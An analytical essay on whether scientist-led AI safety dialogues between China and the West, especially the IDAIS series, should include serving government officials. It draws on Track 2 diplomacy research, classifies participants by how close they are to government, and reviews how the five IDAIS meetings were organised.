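# Whether scientist dialogues on AI safety should include serving government officials

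## Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2, and who counts as an official

Unofficial dialogues on AI safety are meetings at which scientists and policy experts from different countries, especially China and the United States, discuss the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and try to agree on what governments should do about them. Participants cannot conclude treaties or pass laws at these meetings. They compare research, get to know one another and often publish a consensus statement, a joint text that they sign by name. The convenor is the organisation that designs the meeting, invites the participants and usually raises the money. A partner institution in the host country often helps run the meeting and deals with the local authorities.

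One such series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang initiated in October 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a small organisation that takes no money from AI companies, supports the series. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* lists five meetings: Oxford (2023), Beijing and Venice (2024), Shanghai (2025) and London (2026).

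Convenors have to decide whether serving government officials should take part. Opponents argue that participants speak more candidly without officials present. They also expect a bolder text, because no signatory has to worry about seeming to commit a government. Supporters reply that an official who took part can bring the results into government more easily than an outsider can. Opponents answer that including officials leads to state vetting of the guest list, the agenda or the final wording.

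All four claims depend on being able to tell which participants are officials and which meetings include them. The usual terms for these distinctions come from diplomacy.

### The three tracks

Track 1 means official talks between governments, in which participants speak for their states. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a recent example, an official AI forum where Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, delivered the American remarks and a director-general of the European Commission delivered the EU's statement.

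Track 2 dialogues are unofficial talks among people who hold no government post. Track 1.5 dialogues are also unofficial but include some serving officials, usually in a private capacity. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* (2019), by Jennifer Staats and two colleagues at the US Institute of Peace (USIP), defines the terms in substance this way. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs both kinds of dialogue, makes the same distinction. So does *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief on what American and Chinese experts can safely discuss about advanced AI. Guest and Williams expect most of their advice on Track 2 to apply to Track 1.5 as well.

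A dialogue can move from one track to another. The contacts that led to the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as a Norwegian scholar's unofficial initiative and became full negotiations between the two leaderships.

The numbering dates from 1981, when the American diplomat Joseph Montville and William Davidson published "Foreign Policy According to Freud" in *Foreign Policy*. Montville's *Track Two Diplomacy* (2006) quotes the article's definition of Track 2 as "unofficial, non-structured interaction" that is "always open-minded, often altruistic" and assumes that people can settle conflicts by appealing to good will and reason. Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015) credits Montville with a drier wording from the same year, about informal interaction between members of adversarial groups that aims to develop strategies,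 influence public opinion and organise resources. Neither version mentions the participants' employers.

Montville wanted fellow diplomats to take unofficial talks seriously, but Jones recounts that many thought them irrelevant or a nuisance. Officials had by then been suspicious of private envoys for nearly two centuries. The Logan Act of 1799 made it a crime for an American to deal with a foreign government without authority in order to influence a dispute with the United States. Montville himself wrote in 1987 that Track 2 is "in no way a substitute" for official relations. Jones regrets that the practice came to be called "diplomacy", because with rare exceptions the people who do it are not diplomats.

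He also doubts that any definition can cover every case, and the participants he describes show why. They range from people with no connection to official life, through non-officials who are very close to their governments, to officials "acting in their private capacity". Jones counts a meeting that includes such officials as Track Two, whereas USIP would class it as Track 1.5. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for convenors whose third author co-founded the Safe AI Forum, offers a third test. It recommends dialogues without "official representatives" of governments. This rules out people who represent a state but leaves open whether participants may work for one.

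Suppose a regulator from Singapore attends a scientists' meeting and speaks only for herself. Under USIP's definition the meeting is Track 1.5, but under Jones's usage it can still be Track 2, and the guide by Guest and colleagues arguably allows her to attend. Some writers also extend Track 1.5 to cover non-officials who attend under something close to instructions from their governments. USIP's definition has a practical advantage over the other approaches, because outsiders can usually find out who employs a participant but seldom who has instructed one.

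### Private capacity and the Chatham House Rule

People who attend in a private capacity speak for themselves and do not bind any institution. According to USIP, this frees officials to go beyond their government's talking points and to try out ideas on foreign counterparts before those ideas enter the official policy process. Guest and colleagues note that non-officials in Track 2 talks may keep close professional contacts in government, as long as everyone present understands that they are speaking for themselves. This understanding exists only among the participants, so it does not change anyone's employment contract, and a superior at home is free to ignore it.

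Scientists held talks in a private capacity long before Montville named the practice. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, an essay in Noema, likens IDAIS to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Noema is the magazine of the institute that co-hosted the Venice meeting. The Pugwash conferences grew out of a 1955 appeal whose signatories, including Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, spoke "not as members of this or that nation". In practice, the Soviet participants had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs. Guest and colleagues expected a similar imbalance between Chinese and American participants in AI dialogues.

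A separate convention, the Chatham House Rule, governs what participants may repeat after a meeting. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, wrote the rule, and RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a note by the research institute Resources for the Future, dates its formal adoption to 1927. Participants are "free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who said it, where the speaker works or who else was there. The rule does not make the content of the discussion secret, though people sometimes think it does. Convenors who want more protection can hold a meeting off the record.

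An official may well want both safeguards. Speaking in a private capacity means that a remark does not commit the ministry, and the Chatham House Rule bars participants from attributing the remark to the ministry in print.

A signed consensus statement is somewhat at odds with this kind of anonymity, because each signatory chooses to give up some of it. Guest and colleagues advise convenors to consider keeping the participant list confidential, which makes it easier for some people to attend and talk freely but may make the dialogue less credible. As a compromise, they suggest announcing only some of the names. Outside researchers have uneven evidence about who took part, because the signatures are public but people who attended without signing may not appear in any public record.

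### Degrees of official status

A serving official is someone currently employed by a government ministry, agency or statutory body (a body created by law to carry out public functions). Many people who attend AI dialogues only just meet or only just miss this definition. The table lists seven grades, from the closest to government to the furthest from it, with one real post for each. The people in all seven posts have signed at least one IDAIS statement, according to the series' own web page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

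| Grade | Example | IDAIS statements signed, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving diplomat or regulator | Ong Chen Hui, assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) | Venice |
| Employee of a statutory or international body | Karine Perset, acting head of the AI and Emerging Digital Technologies Division at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) | Oxford |
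| Staff of a government AI safety institute | Kwok-Yan Lam, executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Beijing, Venice |
| Quasi-official body | Wang Zhongyuan, director of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Beijing, Venice |
| Government adviser | Zeng Yi, member of the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |
| Former official | Sana Khareghani, former head of the UK Government Office for Artificial Intelligence | Oxford |
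| Independent academic | Stuart Russell, professor at the University of California, Berkeley | Oxford, Beijing, Venice |

The web page lists the posts without dates, so a signatory may have held a different post when signing. But the programme in IMDA's *ATxAI 2024* (2024) lists Ong at the same rank in the year of the Venice meeting. IMDA is a statutory body, which might place her one row lower, though it also calls itself a regulator in IMDA's *Top scientific minds gathered in SG to advance AI*. Either way, she is a serving official. If she took part in the Venice discussions as well as signing the text, at least part of that meeting was Track 1.5 by USIP's definition.

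Perset's case is different because the OECD belongs jointly to its member states. She works on policy for governments, but none of them employs her, so under a strict reading of the definition she would not count as an official.

AI safety institutes, which governments set up to test advanced models and study their risks, are hard to classify as a group. The same IMDA programme lists Elizabeth Kelly as director of the US institute, within the Department of Commerce, so she was a government employee. It lists Lam only by his posts at Nanyang Technological University, so he appears there as an academic, whereas on the IDAIS page he appears as the head of a government institute.

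Quasi-official bodies are outside the ministries, but a government funds them, supervises them or relies on them for policy work. Guest and colleagues give BAAI as an example. China's central government and the Beijing municipal government both fund it, and in 2023 it was also one of the leading developers of frontier AI models. They could think of no real American equivalent. It is therefore difficult to apply one guest-list rule to both countries, because a convenor who excludes ministry staff will exclude most of the American state's AI expertise and rather less of China's.

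Advisers can be just as hard to classify. In his UN role, Zeng advises an international organisation, not a national government, but his main employer is the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research body, so he could reasonably move up a row.

Including former officials is less disputed. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, counts them as non-governmental participants in Track 2, alongside academics and civil society leaders. Former officials have also run many Track 2 dialogues. Harold Saunders, who helped negotiate the 1978 Camp David peace agreement as an assistant secretary of state, later took part in talks between Russian and American civilians and from 1993 ran a long unofficial dialogue on Tajikistan. Former officials like Saunders no longer answer to a minister, but they may still be able to contact ministers directly.

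### Five ways an official can be involved

A convenor may deal with officials without inviting them, and officials who attend may play a small or large part.

Officials may only know that a meeting is taking place, which does not imply that they approve of it. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, often heard about unofficial dialogues while in office and was "somewhat leery" of them. In his foreword to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he recalls that he more than once had his staff tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a particular initiative.

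Officials may also receive a briefing once the participants have agreed on their text. At the 2024 IDAIS dialogue in Beijing, the first day's discussions led to a statement proposing red lines, meaning capabilities or behaviours of AI systems that nobody should ever develop or allow. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day, and held similar meetings with officials after the Shanghai dialogue in 2025. Such briefings are one route for transmission, the passage of ideas or text from an unofficial dialogue into government decisions. USIP calls this "transfer", as the research literature does, and lists other routes, including confidential memos, speeches and newspaper articles.

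An official who joins a single session goes a step further by taking part in a discussion. In Venice in 2024, a group of policymakers came for the second day, received the statement and discussed with the scientists how the international community might act on it.

In other dialogues, officials attend throughout. NTI gives the example of the China–US Strategic Nuclear Dynamics Dialogue, in which serving government and military officials met with retired officials and think-tank experts from 2004 to 2019. Two American research organisations ran it, first the Center for Strategic and International Studies and later the Pacific Forum.

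Finally, an official may sign the text, as Ong did at Venice. Signing does not require attending the whole meeting. The *International Dialogues on AI Safety* page lists Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, both among those who joined the scientists on the second day at Venice and among the signatories. An official can also attend every session without signing the statement.

Governments sometimes convene these dialogues themselves. Singapore organised a second International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026). One participant, Yuma Kurihara of Japan's AI Safety Institute, was a state employee attending a meeting organised by another state.

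## The case for and against having officials in the room

An official who sits through the discussions can affect a dialogue far more than one who only hears about it afterwards. The arguments for and against inviting officials are mostly about those who sit through the discussions. These arguments depend on assumptions about how officials and scientists behave, some of which hold better in some countries than in others.

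### Candour

One argument against including officials is that they make the discussion less candid. Other participants tend to treat an official's words as a sign of government policy, even when the invitation says the official is attending in a private capacity. An official who expects this will stay close to the agreed line. An academic whose institute depends on a ministry has a reason not to contradict an official from that ministry in front of foreigners. The foreigners may stop exploring a question and start lobbying the official, as the one person who can report their views to a minister.

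Experience in Southeast Asia suggests that having officials attend meetings in a private capacity gives weak protection. The political scientist Herman Kraft wrote in 2000 that observers generally saw this private capacity as a "polite fiction", because the line between official and unofficial was unclear in such meetings. His article is reprinted in Ball and Kwa (2010), *Assessing Track 2 Diplomacy in the Asia-Pacific Region*.

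From the 1980s, Herbert Kelman of Harvard University brought together people close to Israeli decision makers and people close to the Palestine Liberation Organization in "problem-solving workshops", confidential meetings at which members of two hostile groups analyse their conflict together. *The Transformation of Intractable Conflicts* (2014), the Weatherhead Center's announcement of a conference in his honour, describes his participants as influential people who are not directly involved in making policy and can therefore be more flexible with one another. Kelman recognised that choosing such people could have a drawback. *The Problem-Solving Workshop*, by Kelman and Cohen, discusses "potentially conflicting requirements" for changing participants' minds and for getting those changes into policy. A professor, for example, can change her mind at little risk but has no government position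 from which to act on her new view.

The main objection to excluding officials is that the state can still influence the discussion through the other participants. Guest and colleagues thought that the Chinese participants' closer government ties might limit what they could say and change how others interpreted their words. If a laboratory director faces the same consequences for a careless remark as a ministry official does, excluding the official will not make the director more candid.

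The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, had a similar imbalance. Their organisers presented them as scientific meetings and claimed that scientists could set national loyalties aside for a time. But the Soviet members had closer ties to their government, so the unofficial format did not give both sides the same freedom. Historians whom Guest and colleagues quote concluded that participants could never fully give up their national allegiances, although the scientific ideal probably helped to preserve goodwill when relations between the blocs were bad.

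Excluding officials is therefore likely to free some participants more than others. It helps most where academics are independent of the state but would still be careful in front of a minister's staff. However, the dialogue also loses information that officials have and scientists do not, such as which proposals a government has already considered and rejected. Kraft counts access to privileged information among the advantages of working closely with governments.

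### A bolder text

Each signatory of a consensus statement can ask for changes as a condition of signing, so the wording tends to move towards what the most cautious signatory will accept. That signatory is often an official, because readers may take an official's signature as a commitment by the government. As a result, "governments must" becomes "governments should consider", or the clause is dropped.

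An official's power over the text comes more from signing it than from attending the meeting. A convenor can invite an official to the discussions but ask only the scientists to sign. The official then has no formal veto, though the scientists may still soften a clause out of courtesy or because they hope to win the official over.

Objections from some members can stop a network from issuing a statement, as happened in 1997 at the ASEAN Institutes for Strategic and International Studies (ASEAN-ISIS). This group of policy institutes consults regularly with the foreign ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Some members drafted a statement criticising Hun Sen's coup in Cambodia, which was about to join ASEAN. Others objected that the statement violated the principle of non-interference, and the network never issued it. Kraft, in Ball and Kwa's collection, uses the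 case to illustrate the influence of newer member institutes that are government agencies, but he does not identify the objectors. The draft still reached the desks of some foreign ministers.

Critics of the argument point out that a convenor can produce a bold text by choosing agreeable scientists. Guest and colleagues advise convenors to invite people who want to solve the problem and are ready to look beyond official positions. This is sensible advice for a productive meeting, but it also makes agreement more likely before anyone has spoken. A government that reads the guest list may conclude that the scientists already held the views in the statement. Kraft mentions similar complaints about Track 2 in Southeast Asia, where critics spoke of "group-think" and convenors repeatedly invited certain people while leaving others out.

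A government may learn more when one official signs a modest clause than when twenty scientists sign a strong one, because the official has more reasons to refuse.

Participants may also censor themselves even when no official asks them to. Sheldon Simon studied the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), a regional network of institutes founded in 1993. In a 2002 article, he reported that Track 2 specialists tended to limit their ideas to what they believed governments would accept. CSCAP's founders had wanted a non-governmental body in which officials took part in their private capacities, so it is unclear from his finding how much of this self-censorship came from officials' presence and how much from the specialists' own wish to be useful to governments.

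### Vetting

An official usually needs permission from their ministry to attend an international meeting. The ministry may ask who else will be there, what the participants will discuss and whether they will sign anything, and it can attach conditions to its approval. Inviting one official may therefore give a government a say over the whole event.

How much say a convenor has over which officials attend probably depends on the kind of invitation. Guest and colleagues note that in talks between governments, organisers can generally choose which governments to invite, but each government chooses whom it sends. A convenor who asks a ministry for "a representative" similarly lets the ministry choose who attends. Inviting a named official in a private capacity gives the convenor more control, although the ministry can still refuse permission.

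CSCAP's dealings with China weaken this argument, because they suggest that a state might interfere in a meeting even if no official attended. CSCAP's founders hoped that an unofficial forum would be a safe place to discuss Taiwan. China would join only if CSCAP never discussed Taiwan or relations across the Taiwan Strait and did not admit a member committee from Taiwan. The other committees agreed. In a 2009 postscript to his article, Kraft describes further conditions that CSCAP's Chinese representatives presented for its general conference, including a pre-approved list of Taiwanese scholars who could take part.

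The people on that list were scholars, so this was vetting of academics. China had influence because the other members wanted it in the network, and a convenor who needs Chinese scientists for an AI dialogue is in a similar position. The case is an imperfect test because serving officials took part in CSCAP. But a state has other ways to screen an academic meeting. China, for example, requires prior approval for some scholarly exchanges.

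Governments can also intervene after the scientists have finished. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) argues that scientist-led exchanges can make AI safety less political, while state-led efforts cannot escape politics. It also warns that some scientists bring political biases, and that policymakers can co-opt, reframe or blame "independent" expertise for their own purposes. One of its main examples of a successful scientist-led venue is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose members are governments, so the example supports scientific leadership more than it supports excluding governments.

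Excluding officials carries a political risk too. Guest and colleagues warn that officials may see participants as making foreign policy without authority, and that the backlash could reduce the influence of the participants or of AI safety as a field. They did not think a convenor could or should hide participants' names from governments, even when hiding them from the public. A convenor who excludes officials should therefore still expect governments to know about the meeting.

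### Transmission

Supporters of inviting officials expect them to defend what they helped to shape. An official who has argued over a clause knows why the scientists wanted it and which colleagues will object. That official can also put the wording into a government draft without waiting for an outsider to request a meeting.

For an official's presence to be useful, the official must be responsible for the relevant policy, be senior enough to influence it and stay in the post long enough to act. A junior official may only write a memo that nobody reads. The other participants may be just as guarded in front of a junior official as in front of a senior one, so the dialogue could lose candour and gain very little.

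In research on peace talks, Ronald Fisher defined transfer as the movement of effects, such as changed attitudes, and outcomes, such as frameworks for negotiation, from unofficial work into official decisions. *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) quotes this definition alongside a newer one that also includes effects on public opinion. Fisher's narrower definition is closer to what convenors of AI dialogues hope to achieve with officials.

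Unofficial talks have certainly influenced governments. *Paving the Way* (Fisher, 2005) collects case studies of this, beginning with the conflict between Malaysia and Indonesia in the 1960s. But because the book brings together the strongest available evidence of success, it cannot show how often such talks fail.

Çuhadar (2009), in *Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy*, compared four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, some on water and some on the status of Jerusalem. Most relied on recruiting influential people. They affected the process of the official negotiations, for instance what negotiators learned, more than the outcome. Influential participants alone had not been enough for the one successful transfer to the outcome that Çuhadar found. The organisers had also carried out their transfer strategies well, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political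 will to act.

She also found that it was a barrier when people or ideas moved from the unofficial talks into the official negotiations on only one side. Fisher, Tadevosyan and Çuhadar (2023) conclude in *Track 2 Dialogues*, a review of the evidence for USIP, that such one-sided transfer reduces the chance of success however close the participants are to decision makers. If one country sends officials to an AI dialogue and the other sends professors, the talks may influence only one government, which is of little use for any measure that both must adopt.

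According to the same review, some scholars argue that participants influence negotiations more the closer they are to decision makers, but a growing number of empirical studies have found that the relationship is not straightforward. In the Israeli–Palestinian case, the United States and other mediators were key in carrying some ideas from the workshops into the negotiations. Another group of researchers considered it essential for a dialogue to have a senior politician as a mentor. Convenors cannot control the timing, however, and David Capie, who studied Southeast Asia, found that ideas were most likely to pass from dialogues to decision makers in times of change, when decision makers are looking for new ones.

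An evaluation of more than 100 dialogue projects funded by USIP found that projects trying to change institutions did better when they engaged mid-level leaders and when top leaders knew about the dialogue and supported it. The top leaders did not need to take part. On this evidence, briefing a minister well may be as useful as inviting them, while a mid-level official may be worth inviting. However, many of the projects dealt with conflicts within countries and aimed to spread understanding through communities, which is very different from persuading two governments to regulate AI.

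Even a well-connected dialogue needs an active official process to feed into. Paffenholz and Hashem studied the wars in Yemen and Syria, drawing on 31 interviewees and 25 workshop participants. People in both countries tried to transfer ideas from unofficial dialogues into the official peace talks but mostly failed, largely because those talks had stalled. Some of the bodies studied were Track 1.5, so a closer link to officials did not solve the problem. A 2025 commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS similarly argues that Track 2 in Southeast Asia must feed into official channels to be meaningful but cannot replace political action.

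None of these studies measures what an official's attendance adds. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 Israeli–Palestinian initiatives from 1992 to 2004 and interviewed 19 practitioners. The practitioners shared beliefs about what helps ideas reach the political process, but nobody had yet validated those beliefs, and they did little to plan for that transfer. Fisher (2020), in *Transfer Effects from Problem‐Solving Workshops to Negotiations*, proposes a model with eight sequential components but concedes that the exact contributions of such workshops to peace are "likely unknowable". A direct comparison would need similar talks held with and without officials, and few exist apart from the US–China nuclear dialogue, which ran first with officials and then without.

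### The autonomy dilemma

Kraft's article, which Ball and Kwa include among the classics in the field, explains why a convenor may be unable to have both influence and independence, a problem he calls the "autonomy dilemma". Unofficial networks that stay close to governments gain privileged information and a direct route into policy. That access depends on good relations with officials, which sharp criticism could damage, so the networks' analysis becomes more cautious. Kraft argues that if this continues, the networks will eventually lose their value as a source of new ideas, which was a large part of what they had to offer governments.

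The dialogues in Southeast Asia brought benefits that a convenor of AI dialogues would welcome. ASEAN-ISIS recommendations contributed to the creation of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security forum for governments. In 2001 the Forum adopted a working definition of preventive diplomacy and a statement of principles, both of which a CSCAP working group had developed. It also took up several CSCAP agreements on managing the oceans.

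The drawbacks Kraft lists are the unreleased statement on Cambodia, the ban on discussing Taiwan and a dependence on official goodwill. Governments gave financial and political support to activities that reinforced their policies, and could withdraw it. In 1998 the head of Indonesia's Centre for Strategic and International Studies threatened to close the institute when he felt political support for it was fading.

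Kraft also looked at activist networks, which he calls Track 3. These groups had kept their distance from governments and could criticise them freely, but they lacked an audience able and willing to act on what they said. He suggested that Track 2 institutes work with these networks to recover some independence. He recognised that this would be difficult because the institutes wanted to help governments make policy, while the activists wanted to mobilise the public against it.

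By 2009 Kraft was more resigned and thought Track 2 participants might have to accept the dilemma. Cooperation between CSCAP and the Forum had grown, and governments gave some CSCAP reports a prominent place in their meetings. CSCAP's leaders knew about the dilemma and still chose to move closer to the governments.

His account is a qualitative argument based on one region and does not isolate the effect of officials' attendance. Government funding, the membership of government agencies, and the institutes' wish to be useful could all have made the networks cautious. If these were the main causes, asking officials to leave the room would have changed little. The same concern applies to AI dialogues that exclude ministry staff but rely on quasi-official bodies as partners.

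### The 2023 guidance for AI dialogues

Guest and colleagues wrote their guide in October 2023, when little had been published on AI safety dialogues. They drew on three comparable cases, handbooks for Track 2 practitioners and their own knowledge of AI governance. They had in mind a dialogue focused on catastrophic risks from AI systems that do not do what their developers intend. Its participants would come from American and Chinese institutions, and most of them would have a technical background.

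Guest and colleagues treat the absence of official representatives as part of the dialogues' design and do not compare it with a Track 1.5 alternative. Their reasons come from their aims for the meetings. They want participants to look for the truth together, and they expect talks between governments to turn into negotiations. They want participants to speak under the Chatham House Rule, which is unusual in intergovernmental meetings. They also want organisers to choose individuals who will engage constructively, and organisers lose much of that choice when governments appoint delegates. Finally, they hoped that expert networks would converge on safety measures and then urge their own institutions and countries to adopt them, as such networks seem to have done in nuclear arms control.

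These are good reasons to keep an AI dialogue from becoming a summit, but weaker reasons to exclude one regulator who attends in a private capacity, because a convenor can invite that person by name, apply the Chatham House Rule and refuse to negotiate. Some of the concern still applies. Guest and colleagues advise making sure participants understand the limits of one another's influence, since trust suffers when someone's institution acts against the views that person expressed. Participants may find it harder to remember those limits with an official, because they are likely to associate an official with everything the government does.

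The advice on choosing participants includes two criteria that are in tension. The ideal guest has good connections to the groups the dialogue is meant to influence and is also willing to go beyond official positions. Former officials and well-connected academics may meet both criteria. A serving official usually has the connections but less freedom to go beyond official positions.

The guide acknowledges that its evidence is limited. The Track 2 handbooks deal mainly with violent conflict, often between groups within a country. The guide describes the literature on Track 1.5 as seemingly thinner still and leaves the search for good practice there to future research. It also welcomes the British government's AI Safety Summit and predicts that different kinds of dialogue will complement one another. The guide therefore offers useful advice on running a meeting without officials, but little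 evidence that such a meeting works better than one with officials.

### An illustrative calculation

Simple arithmetic shows how a bolder text trades off against easier transmission. The figures here are illustrative and come from no study.

Suppose a draft statement has ten clauses. Four are ambitious, such as a red line with a means of checking compliance, and have a weight of 3 each. The other six are modest, such as a call to share research on testing, and have a weight of 1 each. The total weight is 4 × 3 + 6 × 1 = 18. Without officials in the room, each clause has a 5% chance of being adopted by governments, so the statement's expected value is 0.05 × 18 = 0.9.

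With officials in the room, the four ambitious clauses are dropped and the six modest ones each have a 10% chance, for an expected value of 0.10 × 6 = 0.6. Leaving officials out is better in this case, even though their presence doubles the chance of each remaining clause. Officials would have to raise that chance to 15% to match the expected value without them, since 0.15 × 6 = 0.9.

The answer changes if all ten clauses have a weight of 1. The statement is then worth 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 without officials and 0.10 × 6 = 0.6 with them, so inviting them is better.

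Let *p* be the chance of adoption without officials and *q* the chance with them. Let *H* be the total weight of the clauses that officials remove and *L* the total weight of the clauses that remain. Inviting officials gives the higher expected value when *q*/*p* is greater than 1 + *H*/*L*. In both cases, *q*/*p* is 2. When the ambitious clauses weigh 3 each, the threshold is 3, so excluding officials is better. When they weigh 1 each, the threshold is about 1.67, so inviting officials is better. The two options are equal when each ambitious clause weighs 1.5.

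The calculation makes other assumptions that a convenor could dispute. Governments may be much less likely to adopt a red line than a call for shared research. Officials may hedge the ambitious clauses instead of removing them. A junior official may not improve the chance of adoption. The table starts from the first version of the example and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Value without officials | Value with officials |
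|---|---|---|
| First version: ambitious clauses weigh 3 and officials remove them | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| All ten clauses weigh 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Ambitious clauses have only a 1% chance without officials | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| Officials hedge the ambitious clauses to a weight of 1, and all ten clauses have a 10% chance | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| The official adds nothing, so the six remaining clauses keep a 5% chance | 0.9 | 0.3 |

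Two convenors could therefore agree on how officials behave and still invite different people. One might believe that a few red lines matter more than the rest of the statement and that governments could accept them. The other might think that governments would ignore the red lines no matter who signed them.

The calculation also counts only adoption as a benefit. Guest and colleagues saw another use for a public text, letting people in each country know that experts in the other are worried too. A strong statement could do that even if no government adopted any of it.

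## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: scientists draft, then officials are briefed

A convenor who wants both a bold text and a hearing in government can try having scientists agree on a statement among themselves before officials hear about it. IDAIS did this at three of its five meetings. This order should reduce hedging, provided that officials have no influence on the draft. Whether it helps the scientists' message reach policymakers depends on who attends the briefing and what they do next.

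### The five meetings

The Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, started in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an American non-profit that researches AI safety. By May 2025 it had become independent, as FAR.AI announced in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on the Forum's board.

| Meeting | Date and place | Partners | Reported session with officials or policymakers |
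|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | October 2023, Ditchley Park | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | None |
| Beijing | 10–11 March 2024, Aman Summer Palace hotel | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Senior Chinese officials, on the second day |
| Venice | September 2024 (three days), Casa dei Tre Oci | Berggruen Institute | Policymakers, on the second day |
| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Senior Chinese officials, after the technical talks |
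| London | 17–19 April 2026, Royal Society | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | None |

FAR.AI organised the Oxford meeting with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley. Noema places the meeting at Bletchley Park, probably confusing it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there on 1 November 2023. CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), is dated 31 October and says the meeting took place "earlier this month", but IDAIS gives 31 October as the date of the meeting itself.

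The Oxford participants wanted to "inform intergovernmental processes". Publishing on the eve of the summit was a good way to get press attention but was unlikely to change the summit's text, because governments usually settle such texts before ministers arrive. Participants may have spoken to officials privately during October. Neither CHAI nor FAR.AI, in *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, mentions a session with officials or says how long the meeting lasted.

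The two-day Beijing meeting was the first with a reported briefing. Company heads, including Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the AI company 01.AI, joined the officials on the second day, according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The Financial Times' *Chinese and western scientists identify ‘red lines’ on AI risks* describes the meeting slightly differently, saying it "included officials from the Chinese government". The accounts are compatible if the newspaper counted the second day as part of the meeting, but someone who read only the newspaper would think officials might have helped write the text.

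The Venice participants spent the first day on early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes, verification and international governance. Their statement then went to a second group of guests, whom three accounts describe differently. IDAIS calls them policymakers and other experts. FAR.AI, in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), calls them policy experts, "including former heads of state". Tobin reported in the New York Times that a few former government officials had joined, and named the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the former Chinese diplomat Fu Ying. None of the three accounts names a serving official among the guests, so the briefing may mainly have reached people who had already left office.

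The Shanghai meeting lasted four days and dealt with deception by AI systems. Afterwards, the scientists spoke to officials and executives. The organisers reported what the scientists emphasised but, unlike after the Beijing meeting, did not report how the officials reacted.

It is uncertain whether the organisers followed the same order in London. Tsinghua University reported that scientists and governance experts drafted and signed the statement over the three days. Neither that account nor Tsinghua's longer one in Chinese, *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), mentions a presentation to officials. Both appeared more than five weeks after the meeting, so there was time to report one. The organisers may have dropped the briefing or held it in private.

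All the reported briefings of serving national officials took place in China. No account mentions an American official at any of the five meetings, although most proposals in the statements would need American as well as Chinese support. Çuhadar's work on Israeli–Palestinian talks, in which transfer on only one side was a barrier to success, suggests this is a serious weakness. Location probably explains part of the imbalance. Guest and colleagues advised convenors to meet on neutral ground, such as Singapore or Switzerland, but a senior Chinese official can attend a meeting in Beijing or Shanghai without having to justify a trip abroad.

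### How well the order of business protects the text

Officials are briefed only after the scientists finish drafting, so none are present to object to a clause. This removes the most direct form of official influence, but other forms are harder to exclude.

Scientists who know they will present their text to senior officials the next morning may soften it, much as specialists in Southeast Asia limited themselves to ideas they expected governments to accept. In Beijing, the scientists still asked governments to prohibit whole classes of AI system. The organisers have not published any drafts, so it is unknown whether an earlier one went further.

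The text may also change between the briefing and publication. The Financial Times reported that the Beijing statement came out "in the days after the meeting", and FAR.AI announced the Venice statement on 15 September 2024, a week after that meeting ended. Robinson, one of the second-day guests, may have signed a finished text, but the organisers could also have accepted changes from her and the other guests during that week.

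Much of the drafting may happen before anyone arrives. The Beijing statement lists five red lines and several measures to enforce them, and 24 people would find it hard to write it from scratch in a single day of discussions. The organisers more likely circulated a draft beforehand, although they have not described how they prepare the statements. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Fynn Heide, the head of the Safe AI Forum, led a delegation to Tsinghua University for talks on AI safety with Andrew Yao and others. Tsinghua did not mention the London text in its account of the visit. If participants do exchange drafts in the weeks before a meeting, who sees those drafts matters more than who is in the room on the first day.

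### Signatories close to government

The signature lists are the best public evidence of how close the participants are to governments. IDAIS's published lists have 19 signatories for the Oxford meeting, 24 for Beijing, 31 for Venice and 32 for Shanghai. Six people signed all four texts: Yao, Russell, Yoshua Bengio, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and two of the organisers, Gleave and Heide.

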